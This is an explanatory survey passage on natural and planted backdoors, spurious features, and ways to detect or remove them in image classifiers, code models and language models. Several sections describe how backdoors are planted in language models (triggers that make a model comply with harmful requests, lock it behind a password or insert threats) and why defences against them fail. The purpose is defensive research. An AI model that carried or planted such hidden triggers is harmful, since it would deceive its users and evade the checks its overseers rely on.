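A natural backdoor is a pattern that switches a model's answer as a planted trigger would, although nobody poisoned the training data. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such patterns. They split a network's score for each class into components that respond to recurring patterns in the training pictures. One person then spent about 13 hours reviewing ten components per class and marked those that responded to something other than the object. After a second person checked the list, 322 misleading features in 233 classes remained.

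A bird feeder can act like a trigger for the label "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet networks labelled them "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder and although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. It never appears in training with any other label, so the network has no example of a feeder without a hummingbird, just as it had no example of the red square without the target label.

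Unlike the square, a feeder is real evidence that a hummingbird may be nearby. Neuhaus and colleagues accept that people use such context too, and call a misleading feature harmful only if it can produce the label by itself. Their remedy subtracts the feeder's contribution from the "hummingbird" score whenever that contribution is positive. It requires no retraining and barely affects accuracy on the ordinary test set.

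In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for patterns by computer. They counted a single kind of change as a backdoor if it switched most inputs to the target label without changing what a person would answer. They found 315 such backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, while the best existing scanner found 65. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture switched 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures to one label. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" switched 90% of the test reviews.

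Some of these cases only loosely fit the definition of a trigger. The most successful type worked 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10 models, but it replaced half of the picture with half of another one, which might well change a person's answer too.

It is also less clear that these patterns come from the data than it was for the bird feeder. A computer search built them to fool particular models, much as an attacker builds an adversarial example, so they need not look like anything in the training pictures. Tao and colleagues therefore built patterns on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different designs. Most patterns switched over 70% of the pictures, which suggests that the networks learned the same features from the same data. A shared way of storing features could also be part of the explanation, as with adversarial examples.

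Recent evidence from language models for computer code links natural backdoors more directly to the training data. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied six of these models, all released before 2025. They looked for variable and function names that would change a model's answer when inserted into a program. Success rates depended heavily on the model and the task. When the task was to say whether a piece of code has a defect, the triggers worked on average 68.06% of the time on UniXcoder but only 6.39% of the time on CodeT5. When models had to summarise or repair code, success rates ranged from about 1% to 22%.

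The natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, which worked almost every time on the defect task. Even the 68% needs some caution, because UniXcoder judged only 65.6% of ordinary programs correctly, and a model that is wrong so often may be easy to push toward either answer.

Chen and colleagues traced some of these triggers to words that appear unusually often with one kind of label. In a code search task, one trigger for queries about files joined five words, including "filename". With the full trigger, the altered programs ranked on average 31% of the way down the search results. Removing "filename" dropped them to 41%, while removing other words usually made little difference. But the five most unevenly distributed words, used as triggers by themselves, did only slightly better than random words. A skewed dataset therefore seems to be part of the cause, though the combination of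 words matters too. Changing training settings such as the learning rate had little effect.

The word "filename" resembles the antlers more than the red square, because a programmer looking for code that reads a file would also take it as a good sign. But the model gives it too much weight. For the query "Read credentials from file", renaming one variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure program, with a secret key written directly into the code, from sixth place to second. The word occurs in 3.66% of the programs in the dataset, so someone could easily set off this effect by accident.

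Natural triggers also changed the model's internal representations less than planted ones did. In the last layer of one model, a planted trigger moved a program's representation by 7.82 units on average and a natural one by 2.82, and programs with the natural trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary ones. Most defences gave inconsistent results. Further training to undo the effect of triggers that the search had already found worked best, cutting UniXcoder's average from 68.1% to 1.2% without reducing its accuracy.

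### Everyday objects as planted triggers

An attacker can also use an ordinary object as a trigger. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for objects that appear alongside many others in two large image collections, ImageNet and Open Images. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. The researchers gave the pictures with jeans a false label and trained a network on these and on correctly labelled pictures without jeans. They did the same with other objects, including wheels, chairs, doormats and chain-link fences.

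These backdoors depend on false labels, so they are not natural in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. On Open Images, networks trained without the false labels gave the target label to 0% of the pictures with the trigger object. Networks trained with the false labels did so for 68%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 79% to 72%. The bird feeder may have become a trigger without an attacker because it appears only with hummingbirds, whereas jeans appear with so many different things that they predict none of them.

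The jeans were already there when the photographs were taken, so the pictures show no signs of editing. Wenger and colleagues tried four defences, and all failed. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in 16% of the networks, and two other methods found less than 10% of the poisoned pictures. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but removing the pictures it flagged and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. The attack had poisoned a fifth of the training data, so the poisoned pictures that Spectral Signatures missed would still have made up about 7% of the original set, many times the share needed to plant a backdoor with a small patch.

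## Tests that change the data, change the input or look inside the model

Learning speed, feature strength and cross-paradigm usefulness are indirect signs of whether a feature is meaningful. Researchers can test a classifier more directly by using a different kind of test data, editing single inputs, or examining its internal activity.

### Testing on a different kind of data

An out-of-distribution test measures a trained classifier's accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data, then compares it with the classifier's accuracy on an ordinary test set. A large drop suggests that the classifier relied on something the new data lack.

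Geirhos and colleagues want such tests to become standard practice. Their stars and moons example shows why the tester's choice of change matters. In the training pictures, shape, position and the number of white pixels were each enough to give the right answer. The table shows roughly how accurate a classifier using only one of these features would be if the tester made one feature at a time unrelated to the answer. Guessing would give 50%.

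| Rule | Ordinary test pictures | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Number of white pixels | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A tester who randomised only the sizes would wrongly conclude that judging by position was sound.

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good test. The new data must clearly differ from the training data, the task must still have a well-defined intended solution, and it should be hard for most current models. White noise, for example, differs from photographs but fails the second condition because it has no correct label. Researchers also need to replace tests as models improve. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, was meant to leave less room for shortcuts than the Turing test. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers looked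 more closely and found more shortcuts than its designers had foreseen.

Some tests set two cues against each other. Standard networks classified a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Skin texture is a real property of elephants, so the networks' mistake was to ignore shape, not to use a meaningless feature. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the feature the network relied on is meaningless.

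These tests can expose ordinary shortcuts, such as relying on grass to recognise cows, but they provide almost no evidence about triggers. A backdoored classifier can pass all of them if the new pictures don't contain its trigger either.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Testers don't always know which link between a feature and the label to break. If the training data come from several sources, they can train the model without one source and then test it on that source, where patterns found only in the other sources won't help it.

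*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to get round a language model's safety training. The classifiers read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could get many answers right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, for instance from the formatting of an email.

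In ordinary testing on Llama 3.1 (2024), a random malicious prompt had a 0.996 probability of scoring higher than a random harmless one. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, this fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, so datasets with only one kind of prompt can't be the only cause. A separate classifier correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

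To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear classifier gives each feature j a weight w_j. Retraining it without dataset i gives a new weight, w_j^(−i), and the feature's retention is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the classifier trains on all the datasets. When one dataset is left out, the weight usually stays above 1.8, but it drops to 0.2 when that dataset is a collection of office emails. The feature's retention is 0.2/2.0 = 0.1, which marks it as a shortcut. A negative retention would mean that the feature now counted as evidence for the opposite answer. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts, depending on the model.

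Retention is a worst-case score, like the cross-paradigm score of Li and colleagues, so it can reject a meaningful feature. If only one dataset contains malicious instructions hidden in the output of a software tool, leaving out that dataset removes every example that would give weight to a feature that detects them. A shortcut found in every dataset, however, would keep its weight. The retention of a planted trigger would depend on where the attacker put the poisoned examples. It would be near zero if they were all in one dataset, but the trigger would look stable if they were spread evenly over all 18.

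Several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, didn't close the gap. Fomin also found that the internal directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify malicious prompts. The shortcuts may therefore be hard to remove without losing useful information.

### Adding or removing a suspected pattern

A tester who suspects a particular pattern can give the classifier two versions of an input that differ only in that pattern. If the output changes, the classifier relies on the pattern.

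Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a score. They added the pattern to pictures that lacked it and that the model did not already assign to the suspect label, then measured how often the model switched to that label. This score is nearly the same as an attack success rate, but it also works for shortcuts that nobody planted. They treated a model as reliant on a pattern if the score was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every pattern they tried.

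Changing the object as well as the pattern shows how much each affects the score. The next table uses the earlier one-weight model, in which a positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "horse". The visible evidence contributes −8 for a horse and +8 for a dog. The square adds 12 in the backdoored classifier and nothing in the clean one.

| Picture | Correct answer | Clean classifier | Backdoored classifier |
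|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, no square | Horse | −8 (horse) | −8 (horse) |
| Horse, square | Horse | −8 (horse) | +4 (dog) |
| Dog, no square | Dog | +8 (dog) | +8 (dog) |
| Dog, square | Dog | +8 (dog) | +20 (dog) |

In the backdoored classifier, adding the square raises the score by 12, and swapping the horse for a dog raises it by 16. The classifier uses both the square and the animal, and the square alone is enough to make it label a horse as a dog. The clean classifier serves as a control. If a real square covered the horse's head, the clean classifier's score would change too, and the tester would know that part of the effect came from hiding the horse.

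The test shows that the model relies on a feature, but not whether that reliance is a mistake. Suppose a different model looks for cancer in scans, and the tester adds a realistic tumour to a healthy patient's scan. The model's answer changes from "healthy" to "cancer", just as the red square changed "horse" to "dog", but this time the correct answer changes too. The model's outputs don't show the correct answer, so the tester has to fill in that column from knowledge of animals or medicine. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject. The correct answer also depends on the task, as in the waterbird example from Steinmann and colleagues.

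Someone has to make the same judgement before any repair. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edit the weights of a single layer so that a picture with an unwanted pattern produces the same internal activity as a copy with the pattern removed. The method works on both backdoor triggers and ordinary spurious correlations, sometimes with only one cleaned picture. It doesn't depend on why the pattern is unwanted, so given pictures of cats with and without their ears, it would presumably teach a network to ignore ears.

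The tester must also think of a pattern before testing for it. Someone who checks whether a model relies on grass won't discover that it relies on a red square. A partial solution is to remove the features that a model is supposed to use and see whether it can still do the task. Geirhos and colleagues mention a model that answered questions about a film without ever seeing the film. Such a result proves that the dataset contains other clues, but it doesn't identify them or show that a model with access to the film would use them.

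### Looking for poisoned examples inside a network

A network's internal activity might reveal a pattern that nobody suspects. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network gives the same label to a real dog and a horse with a square, but for different reasons. Their method needs only the untrusted training set and a network trained on it:

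1. Record the activity of the network's last hidden layer for every training example.
2. Group the records by label and compress each one to ten numbers.
3. Divide each group into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels the same way was only 58.61% accurate, so the separation came from what the network had learned.

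The method worked even when a class contained natural variety. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.9% accuracy and did not split the 7s from the 8s. The researchers suggest that the network must learn to tell a 4 from a 7 to classify ordinary pictures, but does not need to tell a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label.

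Step 3 always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the tester still has to interpret them. One clue is their relative size. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the clusters split 85 to 15, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. A better check was to train a new network without one of the clusters and have it classify the missing examples. The new network assigned 90% to 98% of the examples in poisoned digit clusters to the class they had really come from, and gave 57% to 97% of the examples in clean digit clusters their recorded label.

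This check measures whether the rest of the data supports a label, which is closer to a test of meaning than cluster size is. But if a cluster contains correctly labeled images of dogs with red squares, a network trained without the cluster would still classify them as dogs, and the check would miss the trigger. And if a cluster contains every husky in the dataset, a network trained without it might classify the huskies as wolves, and genuine examples would look poisoned.

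Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a different trace. For each label, they find the direction v in which the internal representations vary most. If R(x_i) is the representation of example i and R̄ is the average for its label, the example's outlier score is

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

Training amplifies the trigger because it is a strong cue, so the poisoned examples end up far from the average in the same direction. The defender removes the examples that lie farthest from the average in that direction and trains again. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures were enough to create a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. After filtering, the error rate on pictures with the trigger was within 1% of a clean network's.

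Tran and colleagues also prove when this kind of separation is guaranteed. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and the variance within both the clean and the poisoned group is at most σ² in every direction. Separation is guaranteed if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. The required distance grows as the trigger gets rarer, from about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned to about 24σ when 1% is.

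The defender doesn't know the target label, so the method removes examples from every class. A defender who allows for 250 poisoned pictures would remove 375 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those would be clean. As with the strength filter, unusual but clean pictures are the most likely to be removed.

The method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it to flag training examples that may be poisoned.

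Subtle triggers are harder to find this way. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean representations don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues, however, got clear separation with some single-pixel triggers, so the outcome must depend on other details of the attack or the network. Researchers have also designed some planted triggers to leave no detectable trace.

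Clustering doesn't pick out natural backdoors either. Tao and colleagues tried it on the natural backdoors they had found in normally trained models. They measured how cleanly each set of pictures split into two clusters, and many sets without backdoor examples split at least as cleanly as sets with them.

### Rebuilding a trigger from a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model may not have its training data. Neural Cleanse, the scanner that Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only the model and some clean inputs. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. Suppose nine labels need patterns of 60 to 100 pixels, and the tenth needs only 9. The tenth label is suspicious because such a small pattern shouldn't affect the model's output more than the whole object in the picture does.

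The scan produces a likely target label and a rough picture of the trigger, which the tester can add to other pictures. But the pattern may be a natural one, like the antlers in clean CIFAR-10 models. If the reconstruction is clear enough, a person can judge whether the pattern belongs to the object.

Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers that change a picture's whole style, for example by making a photograph look like a painting.

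### Backdoor features in language models

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study individual features inside backdoored language models. It begins with another two-by-two comparison, running a clean model and a poisoned one on text with and without the trigger and measuring how strongly each model favours the target label over the original one.

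In one experiment, the trigger was a phrase added to news stories, and the poisoned training examples had false labels. Together, poisoning the model and adding the phrase moved the score 18.7 points towards the target label. The phrase moved the clean model's score by only 0.5 points, and poisoning had almost no effect on text without the phrase. The other 18.2 points appeared only when both were present. By contrast, a meaningful word, such as "dreadful" added to a film review, should also affect a clean model.

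Zeng and colleagues then sorted the 60 internal features that contributed most to each backdoor by type. The table shows the average number of each type across three triggers.

| When the feature is active | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly when the poisoned model reads the trigger | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| Normally, but not when the poisoned model reads the trigger | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Mixed, in both ordinary and triggered text | 10.7 | 24.7 |
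| More in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger | 5.0 | 11.7 |

Attacks with false labels mostly created features dedicated to the trigger. Attacks with correct labels relied more on features that were also active on ordinary text, so backdoor features and meaningful features partly overlapped.

This may be why defences tend to work against only one kind of attack. On Llama 3.1, two defences cut the average success rate of false-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6% but left correct-label attacks at around 90%. Another defence cut correct-label attacks to 30.6% but left false-label attacks at 91.7%. Zeng and colleagues did better by holding the suspicious features at reference levels. Success fell to 10.8% or less in most false-label settings and to 15.4% or less in most correct-label ones. However, they found those features using the trigger and a clean copy of the model, which a defender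 may not have.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested whether one known backdoor could help find others. They examined three backdoors in the same language model. One made it comply with harmful requests, one locked it behind a password, and one made it insert a threatening sentence. For each backdoor, they listed the ten internal features that differed most from the clean model's. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

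The researchers then changed the strength of these features in models with other backdoors. One backdoor made a model reverse its judgements of whether text was positive or negative. Suppressing one feature cut this backdoor's success by 96%, but cut the success of a similar backdoor, which the attacker had planted by editing the weights directly, by only 42%. Strengthening another feature produced the behaviour the attacker wanted on 89% of clean prompts with the first backdoor and 10% with the second.

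The shared features were only moderately reliable for detecting unknown backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a detector on the harmful-request backdoor alone and tested it on others. Its probability of ranking a triggered prompt above a clean one ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They suspect that the features encode a switch between modes of behaviour, though the features' exact role is unclear. If so, a legitimate instruction to answer in a different style might also activate them.

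### Using planted patterns to check explanation methods

Researchers can rarely be sure which features an ordinary network relies on, so they can't easily tell whether an explanation of its outputs is right. Planting a pattern gives them a known answer to check the explanation against.

Adebayo and colleagues planted three patterns in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. They paired each pattern with one class, then tested three kinds of explanation method. Heat maps highlight the pixels that influenced an answer. Concept tests measure how sensitive the prediction of a class is to something the user names, such as stripes. The third kind lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

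Heat maps worked fairly well when the tester knew about the tag and supplied X-rays that contained it. On hand X-rays, four types of map scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map of the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But maps from normal models, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

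Adebayo and colleagues imitated a tester who doesn't know the pattern by comparing maps from faulty and normal models on pictures without it. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault, but their figures are less clear. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four types, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown spurious correlations. But someone with only the faulty model has no normal maps to compare against, and a difference wouldn't show what is wrong.

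Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
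| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and a concept test rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept tests lowered people's confidence in it only to the middle of the scale.

### Searching for triggers without example pictures

A heat map can only highlight what is already in a picture. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested tools that generate images to produce a chosen label. These images might reveal a trigger the tester has never seen.

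Researchers planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet network. Four were patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles, such as the look of jaguar fur. The other four were everyday objects, including a fork that made the network label images as cicadas. The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects worked 31% to 43% of the time.

The researchers first gave 16 heat-map tools pictures that contained the patches. Most of the tools struggled to locate a patch better than a simple program that highlights edges. They then used nine image-generating tools, without giving them any pictures of the triggers. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, but no tool worked for the style triggers. People who saw the images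 from all nine tools did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Accidental shortcuts could be harder to find than planted triggers. Someone investigating a real fault has no list of eight possible causes to choose from, and Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition in which an improved image generator set a new record on the 12 triggers. Across the original study and the competition, researchers found tools that could help people identify every patch and object, but the styles remained hard to identify. Entrants also tried to name four secret objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named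 only the spoon.

Both entries that found all four objects could compare the faulty network with a normal one. The improved image generator looked for differences between the two networks' predictions and penalised images that resembled the target class. The other entry, which *TextCAVs* (2024) describes in more detail, tests how sensitive a network is to concepts that the user names in words. Its automated form picks out concepts that the faulty network is sensitive to but the normal one is not. For example, only the network with the planted trigger should connect a spoon with a lawn mower, since the two objects are unrelated.

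This comparison would miss a shortcut that both networks had learned. For example, if both treated a bird feeder as a sign of a hummingbird, the comparison would discard the feeder along with the bird's beak.
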